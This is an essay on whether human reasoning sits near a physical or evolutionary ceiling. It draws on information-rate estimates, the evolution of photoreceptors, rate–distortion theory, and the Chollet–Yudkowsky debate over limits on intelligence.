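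Comparing a person with a table of answers can seem unfair, because the table wouldn't fit in a brain. A chess tablebase for seven pieces takes over 100 terabytes, and Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, estimate that a brain's synapses could store at most about 50. A player has to work the position out, and nobody has calculated the best possible score for a reasoner who starts from the rules and has three minutes. But people are well below that score, whatever it is, because ordinary chess programs, which also search for good moves without knowing the answer in advance, were already far better than the best people when Anderson and colleagues wrote.

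### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron* in January 2025, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how fast people think. They calculated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second on a wide range of tasks.

Their method counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that a typist's text depends on which keys they hit, not how hard they hit them. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

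The memory and puzzle champions in the survey separate taking in information from acting on it:

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The ratio of sensory input to behavioural output is about 10⁸, which Zheng and Meister call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

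The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The survey behind it runs from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and estimates for speech alone differ by a factor of three. A recommended speaking speed of 160 words a minute gives 13 bits per second if each character carries one bit, but a comparison of 17 languages, which measured how well each syllable predicts the next, gives 39. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) calls the 10-bit estimate contested and lists others, including 52 bits per second for cognition and 10⁷ for the signals that leave the retina. Those two numbers would make the retina's output about 200,000 times the rate of cognition.

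Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people standing and walking. He told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he accepted the argument for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for reasoning.

The larger problem is that neither the rate nor the ratio measures how well anyone reasons. A perfect typist copying the same page at the same speed would also produce 10 bits per second and ignore nearly everything the eyes take in. Choosing one of 32 legal moves in a chess position conveys at most 5 bits, whether the move wins or loses the game. The factor of 10⁸ is therefore not a measure of efficiency and doesn't show that people could think 10⁸ times better.

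Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate they estimate for a whole person, so slow neurons don't explain slow thinking. They attribute much of this slowness to people following one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although examining many at once would let them see further in the same time.

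The same gap may exist in insects. Zheng and Meister measured the turning force of a tethered fly as the scene around it rotated, and found that it carried only 0.62 bits per second of information about the rotation. The H1 neuron, which Bialek found to be close to the limit for judging motion, carries about 100 times as much about the same kind of stimulus. A freely flying insect may do better, since they counted only the turning of a tethered one. But if the result holds, a fly's brain can receive a nearly perfect signal without making nearly perfect use of it.

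### Far from the bound, or just not shown to be near it

Machines can also show how far people fall short of the best possible reasoning, because no system can beat a true bound. When a machine outscores the best people using the same information, people must be below the bound by at least that margin. Chess programs began outscoring the best human players long ago. StarCraft tournaments let programs compete against people only after slowing the programs' actions to a human pace, so they show that people are far from the limit on speed but are weaker evidence about judgement. A human lead over machines is much less informative. People learned more from each word than GPT-3 did in 2020, but both could have been far below the best possible learner, and a later machine might take the lead without any change in people.

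People fall far short of the best possible reasoning on problems that need many exact steps, such as chess endings and mental arithmetic. On problems that require weighing a few clues together, they sometimes come close to the best score possible given the noise in their senses. The closest results come from tasks with two possible answers, where a crude strategy would also score well, or from averages over many people.

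Nobody has calculated the best possible score for the reasoning that interests forecasters most, such as finding a new theory or planning a project over years, so we don't know how close people come to it. Large problems contain many small inferences, and if each adds noise, as in Drugowitsch's experiment, long arguments should often go wrong. People partly make up for this by writing things down, checking each other's work and returning to a problem later, which the experiments don't allow. A reasonable guess is that they are still far from the bound on such problems, but this extrapolates from simpler tasks, much as Cannell extrapolates from eyes to brains.

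## Why selection might perfect a sense and not reasoning

People score so far below the best possible on chess endings and mental arithmetic that physics can't be what stopped them from improving. Several other explanations could account for the contrast with dim-light vision. They have different implications for how much reasoning could improve and whether brains, or only machines, could achieve that improvement.

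### Time

Selection has had much longer to work on photon detection than on human reasoning. The best evidence comes from lampreys, jawless fish whose lineage split from that of jawed vertebrates about 505 million years ago. Biologists used to think that rods evolved after the split, and *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception* treats it as "almost certain" that the common ancestor had no rod vision.

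Two teams overturned this view in 2015 by recording from lamprey photoreceptors. Morshedian and Fain (2015), in *Single-photon sensitivity of lamprey rods with cone-like outer segments*, found that the rods of sea lampreys are about as sensitive to single photons as those of other vertebrates. *A Cambrian origin for vertebrate rods* reports the same for river lampreys. Lamprey rods also feed their signals into cones, as ours do, and rods that evolved separately would be unlikely to share so many features.

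The same evidence shows that rods evolved fairly quickly, probably within about 100 million years. Sea squirts, whose line split from ours about 610 million years ago, have only one visual pigment related to ours, while some lampreys have all five main types, including rhodopsin. Animals that bred once a year would have had about 100 million generations in which to evolve rods. The human line has had only about 250,000 generations since it split from that of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago.

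However, a long time to evolve doesn't guarantee good performance. Cones are older than rods, but in lampreys they are about 70 times less sensitive, because they evolved for speed and bright light. Bacteria have existed far longer than animals, but *E. coli* captures only about 1% of the information available to it in shallow chemical gradients. Human skulls from about 300,000 years ago held brains roughly as large as ours, so the brain seems to have stopped growing. That is hard to explain if reasoning lacked only time, although the brain's wiring could have kept improving without growth.

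Selection may also have been too weak to perfect reasoning in the time available, because chance easily outweighs slight advantages in populations as small as those of our ancestors.

If time is the explanation, brains made of neurons could reason better than ours do, and evolution might eventually produce them.

### Parts that have to fit together

A mutation that makes rhodopsin more stable changes one kind of molecule, and the body copies the improvement into about 120 million rods. Every rod then produces fewer false signals, even if nothing else in the eye changes.

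Improvements in reasoning may depend on each other much more than improvements in a sense do. Suppose an animal predicts each step of a plan correctly 90% of the time. A ten-step plan will work only 35% of the time, so being able to plan that far ahead helps little. With predictions that are 99% accurate, the same plan would work 90% of the time. But an animal that plans only one step ahead gains just nine percentage points from the better predictions. Each ability helps an animal much more if it already has the other. If both require brain tissue that uses a lot of energy, selection may never favour either one alone.

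The rod's history weakens this explanation, because the rod needed several changes too. It evolved from a cone-like cell, and a mouse rod is 20 to 25 times as sensitive as a mouse cone for each rhodopsin molecule that light activates. Researchers have looked for the cause by putting the cone versions of various proteins into rods. Morshedian and Fain (2017) review these experiments in *The evolution of rod photoreceptors* and conclude that no single change alters sensitivity by more than a factor of about two. At that rate, the rod's advantage took at least four or five steps.

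A later experiment suggests that a few large changes could account for most of the difference in sensitivity between rods and cones. In *Genetic manipulation of rod-cone differences in mouse retina*, Morshedian, Jiang and colleagues (2024) bred mice whose rods made only about 15% of the normal amount of transducin, the protein that relays rhodopsin's signal, and about twice the normal amount of the proteins that shut the signal off. Each change alone made rods at least four times less sensitive. Together, the changes made rods nearly 20 times less sensitive, within a factor of two of cones. The experiment made rods more like cones, the reverse of what evolution did, so it can't show how large the original steps were.

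Both studies found changes that affect sensitivity on their own, so selection could have favoured them one at a time. Nobody seems to have done a comparable experiment on reasoning. Some improvements in reasoning might also be easy to copy across the cortex, which uses similar circuits for many abilities, so a mutation that improved those circuits could help all of them. Primate brains can also gain neurons without the neurons becoming much larger. But development limits this kind of change. Wilson's *Constraints on Sensory Processing* reports that nearly all the major divisions of the brain grow together across 131 species of mammal, so selection can't easily enlarge only the useful part.

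If improvements in reasoning do have to happen together, human reasoning may be at a local optimum that engineers could escape by changing many parts at once.

### How much accuracy an extra bit buys

Better perception or reasoning may stop being worth the resources it uses long before it reaches a physical limit. Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes how much accuracy each extra bit of information can add.

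Suppose that the world is in some state X, and that an animal's internal signals represent it as X̃, which may be wrong. Each kind of mistake has a penalty, and the average penalty is the distortion, D. The rate is the amount of information that X̃ carries about X:

I(X; X̃) = H(X) − H(X | X̃),

where H(X) is the animal's uncertainty about the world before the signal arrives, in bits, and H(X | X̃) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The rate–distortion function R(D) is the smallest rate that allows an average penalty of D. No device can do better with fewer bits, whatever it is made of.

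The simplest case is a fair coin that an animal can't see directly. Random guessing needs no information and is right half the time. To be right a share p of the time, the animal needs at least

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits for each toss.

| Share of tosses the animal gets right | Bits needed per toss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

The first 25 percentage points of accuracy require 0.19 bits, and the last 25 require 0.81. Estimating a quantity such as a distance also has diminishing returns. If the quantity follows a bell curve, each extra bit can at best halve the typical error, so the first bit might reduce an error of 8 mm to 4 mm, while the third would only reduce it from 2 mm to 1 mm.

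Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, add the price of each bit. They assume that an animal's total cost is

D + r/β,

where r is the number of bits it takes in and β is higher for animals that process information more cheaply. An animal should take in more information until the next bit costs more than it saves. For the bell-curve example, with the squared error as the penalty, the best stopping point is D = 1/(2β ln 2), or about 0.72/β. The squared error falls as information gets cheaper, but it never reaches zero. Selection would therefore leave some error even if physics allowed a more accurate animal.

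To see what happens as the world gets more complicated, Marzen and DeDeo then imagine an animal that must tell N kinds of things apart, with a random penalty for each possible confusion. If some confusions are almost harmless, a tolerant animal doesn't need more information as N grows. If it can tolerate an average penalty 1% as large as that from random guessing, it needs at most 6.6 bits, even if N is infinite. About one in 100 kinds is a nearly harmless substitute for the right one, so the animal only has to identify the right hundredth of the kinds, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. For a penalty of 0.1%, 10 bits are enough.

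The result changes if every mistake carries some minimum penalty. An animal can keep its average penalty below that minimum only by being exactly right some of the time, and the information it needs then grows with the logarithm of N. If its average penalty is half the minimum, each doubling of N eventually requires at least another half a bit. Marzen and DeDeo expect animals' average penalty to be pushed back towards the minimum whenever the world gets more complicated faster than information gets easier to obtain. Well-adapted animals should therefore be only just able to make the subtlest distinctions that matter to them.

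In one example, they predict that harmless prey that mimic a toxic species will resemble it about as closely as two toxic species resemble each other, because predators gain little from telling toxic species apart. They did not test this prediction.

This theory applies much more to perception than to reasoning. Marzen and DeDeo treat perception as looking something up in a table, and say they leave out the resources needed to process the information afterwards. Reasoning consists mostly of that processing. A chess player can see the whole board and still blunder, so more information about the position wouldn't help.

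Diminishing returns also apply to sight, so the theory has to explain why dim-light vision came so close to a physical limit. The reason may be that the eye receives very little information in the dark. Learning whether a flash occurred provides at most one bit, and an animal that hunts or hides at night can benefit from using nearly all the evidence it gets. In daylight the eye receives far more information than anyone can use, and people discard nearly all of it.

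If diminishing returns explain why selection stopped improving human reasoning, machines could still improve on it. The rate–distortion function applies to them too, but they may use fewer resources per bit. In the bell-curve example, a machine that uses one-hundredth of the resources per bit should stop improving when its typical error is one-tenth as large. The value of that improvement would depend on the problem, because reducing an already harmless error tenfold is worth almost nothing.

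### The price of nerve tissue

Better reasoning may need more nerve tissue than an animal can find food for. The Mexican tetra, a small fish, shows how much energy nerve tissue can use. Its surface form has working eyes, while its cave forms have lost theirs. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) estimated the energy used by the eyes and the optic tectum, the part of the brain that processes signals from them. Vision took 15% of the energy used at rest in a 1-gram surface fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram one, because the eyes and brain make up a smaller share of a larger body.

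In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) found that cavefish also save energy because they have lost the daily rise and fall in energy use. This saved them 27% compared with surface fish, with each form under its natural light conditions.

These measurements show that losing eyes saves energy, but not that the saving caused the loss. Without selection to maintain eyes, harmful mutations could also accumulate until the eyes stopped working. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, think that both processes probably contributed. Selection for better taste or touch could also shrink the eyes as a side effect, because some genes affect several traits. Cavefish embryos still begin to grow eyes, which then degenerate, so any saving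 must come mainly from not maintaining them.

Food may not have been scarce. Charles Breder, who studied the cavefish for years, doubted that it was. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that a different group of blind cavefish produce electric fields at least as strong as those of their surface relatives. Such fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy, so these fish probably had enough food and lost their eyes for reasons other than a lack of it.

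Fish that gained a richer oxygen supply are better evidence that energy limits a sense. About 200 million years ago, some fish evolved a network of blood vessels behind the eye that delivers extra oxygen to the retina. According to *Retinal oxygen supply shaped the functional evolution of the vertebrate eye*, the retina became about 30% thicker in the branch where this network appeared, and it usually became thinner again in lines that lost the network. Limited oxygen had apparently kept the retina thinner. Limited food could have kept the human brain small in the same way.

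But energy use alone can't explain why selection perfected a sense and not reasoning, because dim-light vision also takes a lot of energy. In darkness, a rod must keep pumping out the ions that flow into it, and a mouse rod uses only about 20% as much energy in bright light. Rods therefore use the most energy when they are detecting single photons. Whether selection keeps a sense also depends on its benefit. A surface fish's eyes would use just as much energy in a cave, but the fish wouldn't need them there.

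The brain's energy needs could therefore keep reasoning below any physical limit, but only if better reasoning brought too little benefit to justify the extra energy. These needs also explain the brain's size better than how well it uses its energy. People with similar brains differ greatly in how well they reason, so some improvements probably need little or no extra energy. If energy is the main constraint, there is room for better reasoning wherever more of it is available, including in machines and, in principle, in larger brains in well-fed people.

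### Which examples get attention

The contrast between the senses and reasoning may come largely from the examples people choose. An eye that counts photons gets into textbooks and lectures, while few people hear about a mediocre sense. *E. coli* was a celebrated example for decades before anyone measured how well it senses.

Even the human eye is ordinary at some tasks. It can barely detect a lamp flickering at 50 cycles per second, while Morshedian and Fain report that pigeons can detect flicker at up to 140 cycles per second and houseflies at up to 300. Human vision is therefore well below the speed that physics allows and that some other animals' cells achieve. Someone who tested only flicker would conclude that evolution had done a poor job.

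The examples also rarely include lost senses. Culver and colleagues report that underground animals have reduced or lost their eyes in hundreds, and probably thousands, of separate lineages. They also cite an estimate that evolution has reduced or removed features about ten times as often as it has developed them. These losses show that selection often lets a sense decline when it stops being useful, as eyes do in the dark, but not that most senses are poor.

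For a fair sample, researchers would choose species and tasks before they knew how well the animals performed, calculate the limit for each task, measure the animals and publish every result. Nobody seems to have done this. A random sample would probably do worse than the famous examples, which people picked for their success. Even the eye and the ear are far from some of the limits that matter.

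The choice would also be hard to make fairly. Physicists can calculate a limit for counting photons or molecules because the signal is simple, but they can't yet do so for recognizing a face or choosing a mate. A sample restricted to tasks with known limits would therefore leave out most of what animals use their senses for and nearly all the reasoning people care about.

The bias doesn't refute premise 1, that some evolved systems perform close to a physical limit. But if a fair sample showed that only a few senses come close, reasoning would be a typical evolved ability and its shortfall would need no special explanation. This would support the argument's conclusion, since evolved systems would usually stop improving for reasons other than physics. It still wouldn't show how much better a brain made of neurons could reason.

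## What the contrast implies about a ceiling

Even a fair sample of the senses would not settle premise 3, which says that if a physical limit had stopped reasoning from improving, measurement would show reasoning close to that limit. Nobody has shown that reasoning in general is close to such a limit. How much this lack of evidence tells us depends on how likely researchers were to notice a limit if one existed.

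### What finding no sign is worth

Suppose that someone starts out 50% sure that a hard ceiling lies just above human reasoning. Suppose also that existing research would have revealed such a ceiling 30% of the time and would never report one that isn't there. By Bayes's rule, finding no sign of a ceiling lowers the probability to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 41%.

If research would have revealed the ceiling 90% of the time, the 0.7 becomes 0.1 and the probability falls to 9%. The starting figure also matters:

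| Probability of a nearby ceiling beforehand | After finding no sign, if research reveals a ceiling 30% of the time | If it reveals one 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

Research can also wrongly suggest a limit, as it did for *E. coli*. If this happened 20% of the time, the middle row would change to 47% and 11%.

Studies are likely to detect a limit, if there is one, in tasks where people weigh a few clues, but they have almost no chance of detecting one in the search for new theories. No one knows the best possible score for that search, so people could be at the ceiling without any study showing it. Someone who started out 50% confident that they are should therefore stay at about 50%, and more studies of small problems wouldn't help. If five independent searches each had a 30% chance of finding an existing ceiling and all five failed,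 that 50% would fall to 14%, but searches that all avoid the hard problems are not independent.

The same difficulty applies to a biological ceiling. Suppose the best possible brain made of neurons would have an efficiency of 0.1 on some task, relative to an ideal observer, and people have an efficiency of 0.095. People would then perform far below the ideal observer, but neurons could hardly do better. So we can't tell much from a low efficiency about how much brains could improve.

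The conclusion about chess endings doesn't depend on this calculation, because people's blunders already show that they play below the hard ceiling. In mathematics, Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. That is evidence of room above what people had achieved, even if the model needed far more computation than a brain does.

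The starting figure of 50% is only an illustration, and there is reason to choose a lower one. Human reasoning could be just below a hard ceiling because selection pushed it there, or by coincidence. If selection stopped for another reason, such as the energy that nerve tissue uses, only coincidence could have put it there. Suppose that the best possible reasoner is between 1 and 10,000 times as efficient as a person, and that each tenfold range is equally likely. The chance that it is less than twice as efficient is log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5%. If the range ended at 100 times, the chance would be about 15%. Nobody knows the right range, but the conclusion would be true and unimportant only if the ceiling were unusually close.

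### Differences between people

A trait close to its limit should vary little among the people who are best at it. The formula for noisy inference shows why. A person's efficiency is 1 / (1 + x), where x is the ratio of the noise the brain adds to the random variation already in the evidence. Suppose the least noisy brains add a third as much noise as a typical brain, and the noisiest add three times as much.

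| Noise added by a typical brain | Efficiency of a quiet brain | Typical brain | Noisy brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times the variation in the evidence | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 10 times the variation in the evidence | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Near the bound, the quiet brain is only 6% more efficient than the typical one, but the same difference in noise makes it two and a half times as efficient far from the bound.

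In *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*, the highest threshold for seeing a dim flash was 17 times the lowest. This fits the formula, since people are far from the limit on that task, but some of the range may reflect how cautious the observers were. Comparing two dim flashes would be a better test, since people do come close to a limit there, but the five people in Kilpeläinen's experiment are too few to show how much that ability varies.

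Intelligence tests can't show how close human reasoning comes to a ceiling. Test makers rank people by their answers and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means that about 2% of people do better. It doesn't mean that the person reasons 30% better than average, because the scale has no zero. The shape of the curve also can't reveal whether people crowd near a limit, because the test makers chose that shape. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues more broadly that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. It quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test."

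A natural measure of skill in chess endings is how strongly a player favours sound moves over blunders. The tournament players' preference was about seven times as strong as the amateurs'. The amateurs also played much faster, so part of the gap comes from time and training. But if the amateurs had been near the ceiling, more time or training could not have helped them much.

A narrow spread wouldn't prove that a limit exists either. Healthy people's body temperatures differ by only a fraction of a degree, although physics allows an animal to be much warmer or colder. Selection can hold a trait at a useful value that is far from any limit.

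### How far the best people are from the rest

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* uses differences between people to argue for a limit. If the brain determined how well people solve problems, he wrote, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and would take over the world. He argued that above about 130, a higher IQ makes little difference to what people achieve. As evidence, he cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and reported one of 124. Both scores are in the same range as those of many mediocre scientists (Mind Matters, 2018).

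Yudkowsky answered him the same year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He objected that people differ too little for their differences to show what is possible, and compared them to cars of the same model with slightly different engine sizes. Albert Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. It couldn't have had much new machinery either, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If an ability needs ten parts, and half the population carries each one, only about one person in 1,000 has all ten. Selection barely favours parts that so rarely work together, so complicated machinery evolves only when nearly everyone already has most of it.

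He also asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzee isn't much more powerful than the others, so someone who had seen only chimpanzees might conclude that no primate could walk on the Moon. His other example was the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. These examples refute the general rule that the best human marks the limit of what is possible, but they don't show where the limit is for science or planning.

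In 2014 Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, used genetics to argue that even human brains could be far better than any that has existed. Thousands of genetic variants each seem to have a tiny effect on intelligence-test scores, and the effects mostly add up. Suppose that N variants matter equally and that half of all copies in the population are the helpful version. People carry two copies of each gene, so a person has N helpful copies on average, and the standard deviation is √(N/2). Someone with all 2N helpful copies would be above average by

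N / √(N/2) = √(2N) standard deviations.

With 5,000 variants, a person with every helpful copy would be 100 standard deviations above average, or 1,500 IQ points. Hsu also arrived at about 100 standard deviations, though he doubted that IQ scores mean anything that far from the average. Nobody has all the helpful copies because one person is extremely unlikely to inherit them all. In a bell curve, the highest of 8 billion people is expected to be only about 6.3 standard deviations above average.

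Critics question the estimated effects of genes and, more seriously, the extrapolation from them. Estimates from studies of unrelated people can include the influence of family and social background, and comparisons between siblings often find smaller effects. Smaller effects would lower the estimate, but if genes accounted for half of the variation in scores, Hsu's person would still be more than 1,000 points above average.

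The extrapolation is weaker, as the same calculation for height shows. Height also depends on thousands of small genetic effects, and its standard deviation is about 7 centimetres. A person with every variant for tallness would be 100 standard deviations, or 7 metres, taller than average. Someone five times as tall as other people, with the same proportions, would weigh 125 times as much but have bones with only 25 times the cross-section. Effects that add up among ordinary people must therefore stop adding up somewhere. Variants that raise test scores may also harm health, and if many of the variants that lower scores are mildly damaging mutations, removing them would repair the ordinary human brain without redesigning it.

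But Hsu needs only a small part of his extrapolation to be right. A gain of ten standard deviations would put someone far above everyone now alive. A few people have been ten standard deviations above average height, about 2.45 metres, often with serious health problems. His argument therefore gives reason to doubt that the biological ceiling is just above the best reasoners, but it can't show where the ceiling is or that such a brain would be healthy.

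### A ceiling on a task

People who argue about ceilings often mean different things. If a biased coin lands heads 73% of the time and each flip is independent, no one guessing before the flip can be right more than 73% of the time on average. This is a ceiling on the task, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would face it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many important tasks are like this. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they say few real-world tasks have enough room above human performance for AI to pull far ahead, as it did in chess. Elsewhere, they expect a large "irreducible error" caused by the randomness of events. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes similar arguments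 to Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), who say the complexity of the environment limits prediction and therefore intelligence.

Being near such a ceiling can be misleading, because randomness hides differences in skill. Forecasters are often scored by the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

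p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

where lower is better. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. The second forecaster seems to be almost at the limit. But if a betting market also put the chance at 60%, the perfect forecaster could make an average profit of about 17% on each bet, before fees. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that the scores will be close while the small difference is still worth a lot.

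Better reasoning can't recover information that the measurements don't contain, and in some systems more precise measurements do little to get around this limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny measurement error grows until it ruins the forecast. If the error doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

A ceiling on one task does not imply a ceiling on reasoning in general. Proofs, computer programs and chess positions contain little or no randomness, so the best possible score on them is far above what people usually achieve.

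### A ceiling on a learner

A learner who doesn't know the coin's bias has to work it out from the flips. Yudkowsky's reply uses Laplace's rule of succession as an example of a simple learner. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance that the next flip is heads as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a 50% chance, and after 146 heads and 54 tails it gives 72.8%. Information theorists measure a prediction's error in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over those 200 flips, the rule's total error is about 172 bits, compared with 168 for someone who knew the bias from the start, so on a coin like this the rule is within about 2% of the ceiling.

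If the coin instead alternates between heads and tails, the rule keeps giving a probability near 50%, while a person spots the pattern within a few flips. A learner can therefore be almost perfect on one kind of problem and useless on another. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance across all possible problems, as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including those where the past doesn't help predict the future. In the real world, which has regularities, some learners do well on many more kinds of problem than others.

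Solomonoff induction is at the top of his ordering. This theoretical method considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. It can learn any pattern that a short program can generate. No computer can run it, so it is a hard ceiling on learning from data that no real device can reach, and nobody has measured how far below it people are.

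Chollet claims that the learner has a ceiling. His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so that machines and people could be compared. In March 2026 he wrote, in posts quoted by Noahpinion, that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." His comparison with making a ball rounder comes from the same posts, in which he also called an IQ of 10,000 a misconception. He thinks smart people "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet". He said machines would be faster and have unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but that people can get most of these advantages from tools.

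The comparison with a ball assumes that people are already close to the bound. By one standard measure of roundness, which compares surface areas at equal volume, even a cube scores 81% as high as a perfect sphere, so reshaping could raise its score by at most 24%. Chollet is right that a ratio can't grow forever, but we would need a measurement to show that the remaining growth is small.

Towell accepts that people learn efficiently from few examples, but objects that the bound depends on the kind of problem. Human thinking evolved for problems that people can break into a few parts, and it may be poorly suited to others. He also doubts that notebooks make up for a small working memory, the handful of items a person can think about at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but the person still has to examine their relationships a few at a time. There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose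 seven of the 500, and checking one combination per second would take about 47 million years. People avoid checking every combination by using theories to decide which ones matter, so Towell's objection is strongest where no simple theory exists. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins from thousands of interactions at once.

Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that people made. His claim about what people can achieve with tools would then still hold, but he would be conceding that a machine did the part of the reasoning that went beyond their own.

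Test scores don't settle whether people are near the bound. As evidence for Chollet's view, Towell mentions that people score about 85% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles Chollet designed, and that AI systems score much lower. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) has since verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. The model had trained on far more data than any person could read, so its higher score doesn't show that it converts experience into skill more efficiently than people do.

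Some researchers define superintelligence as reaching the learner's ceiling. In the Nautilus article *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes it as flawless at picking out the key features of data and at making predictions wherever prediction is possible. By this definition, failing to predict a random event doesn't count against a system. A machine that was much better than people but still made mistakes would not be superintelligent in Zenil's sense.

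### A ceiling on what extra intelligence achieves

Better reasoning may achieve little if something else limits progress. In 2017 Chollet said that "our environment, not our brain" was the bottleneck, since a clever person raised in the jungle would achieve very little. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* gives a more recent version of the argument. The Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. The article says that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding. Curing cancer, by contrast, requires experiments on living things that take years to respond.

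This limit is easy to calculate for the speed of thinking. If a project takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, instant thinking makes it only 1.25 times as fast. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might speed up 50 times. By the same calculation, that would require thinking to take up about 98% of the time. He expected the researchers to help by choosing smaller experiments, but if AI research is mostly waiting for computers, the speedup would be much smaller.

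The quality of thinking can make more difference than its speed. Suppose that one drug in ten works, and each trial takes eight years. Testing drugs one at a time at random would take ten trials on average, or 80 years, while someone who could tell in advance which drug works would need only eight years. Better reasoning can't shorten a trial, but it can make most trials unnecessary. How many it can eliminate depends on how well the available evidence identifies the right drug, so the ceiling is again set by the task.

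Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to conclude that something is harmless because it has a limit. A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but no protective suit would save someone standing near one. A ceiling on achievement is reassuring only if it is low. Chollet's examples show that a brain needs tools, other people and an education, all of which a machine could have, but they don't show that the ceiling is low.

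### How close people are to the minimum

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He says they filled that role because they got there first, not because they are optimally adapted to it.

Evolution changes minds slowly, while a civilization can develop quickly once a species is able to start one. The first species intelligent enough to do so should therefore build cities before it evolves far beyond that minimum. Human reasoning might then have stopped where it is without reaching any limit. But people had brains about as large as ours for roughly 300,000 years before they built cities, so something besides intelligence may have been missing, such as a stable climate or a large enough population.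 If so, our species could have passed the minimum long before it built cities, and may have been well above it by then.

A mind near the minimum needed to build a civilization could also be near the best possible mind if the gap between the two is small, so Bostrom and Chollet could both be right. Yudkowsky offers evidence that our ancestors still had substantial room to improve. Their brains kept growing for a few million years despite the extra energy they used, and he infers that each addition brought larger benefits than the last. But that growth seems to have stopped, and a trend in brains can't show whether the benefits would continue in machines.

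### Whether there is one scale

Bostrom ranks minds from less to more intelligent, and his book describes AI passing one person's level and then that of all humanity combined. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject this ranking in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in different environments, and a more general intelligence can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environment. There is no natural list of goals and environments and no natural way to weigh them, so any overall score depends on arbitrary choices.

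Suppose a person scores 90 at judging people and 20 at checking proofs, while a machine scores 40 and 95. With equal weights, the machine scores higher overall, 67.5 to 55. If judging people counts for 80% of the total, the person scores higher, 76 to 51. Neither set of weights is more correct, so the question of which is more intelligent overall has no definite answer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within a single field. They think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. So we can't judge a system's overall intelligence from one bizarre mistake or one excellent result. Likewise, we can't judge human reasoning as a whole from people's scores on chess endings and mental arithmetic.

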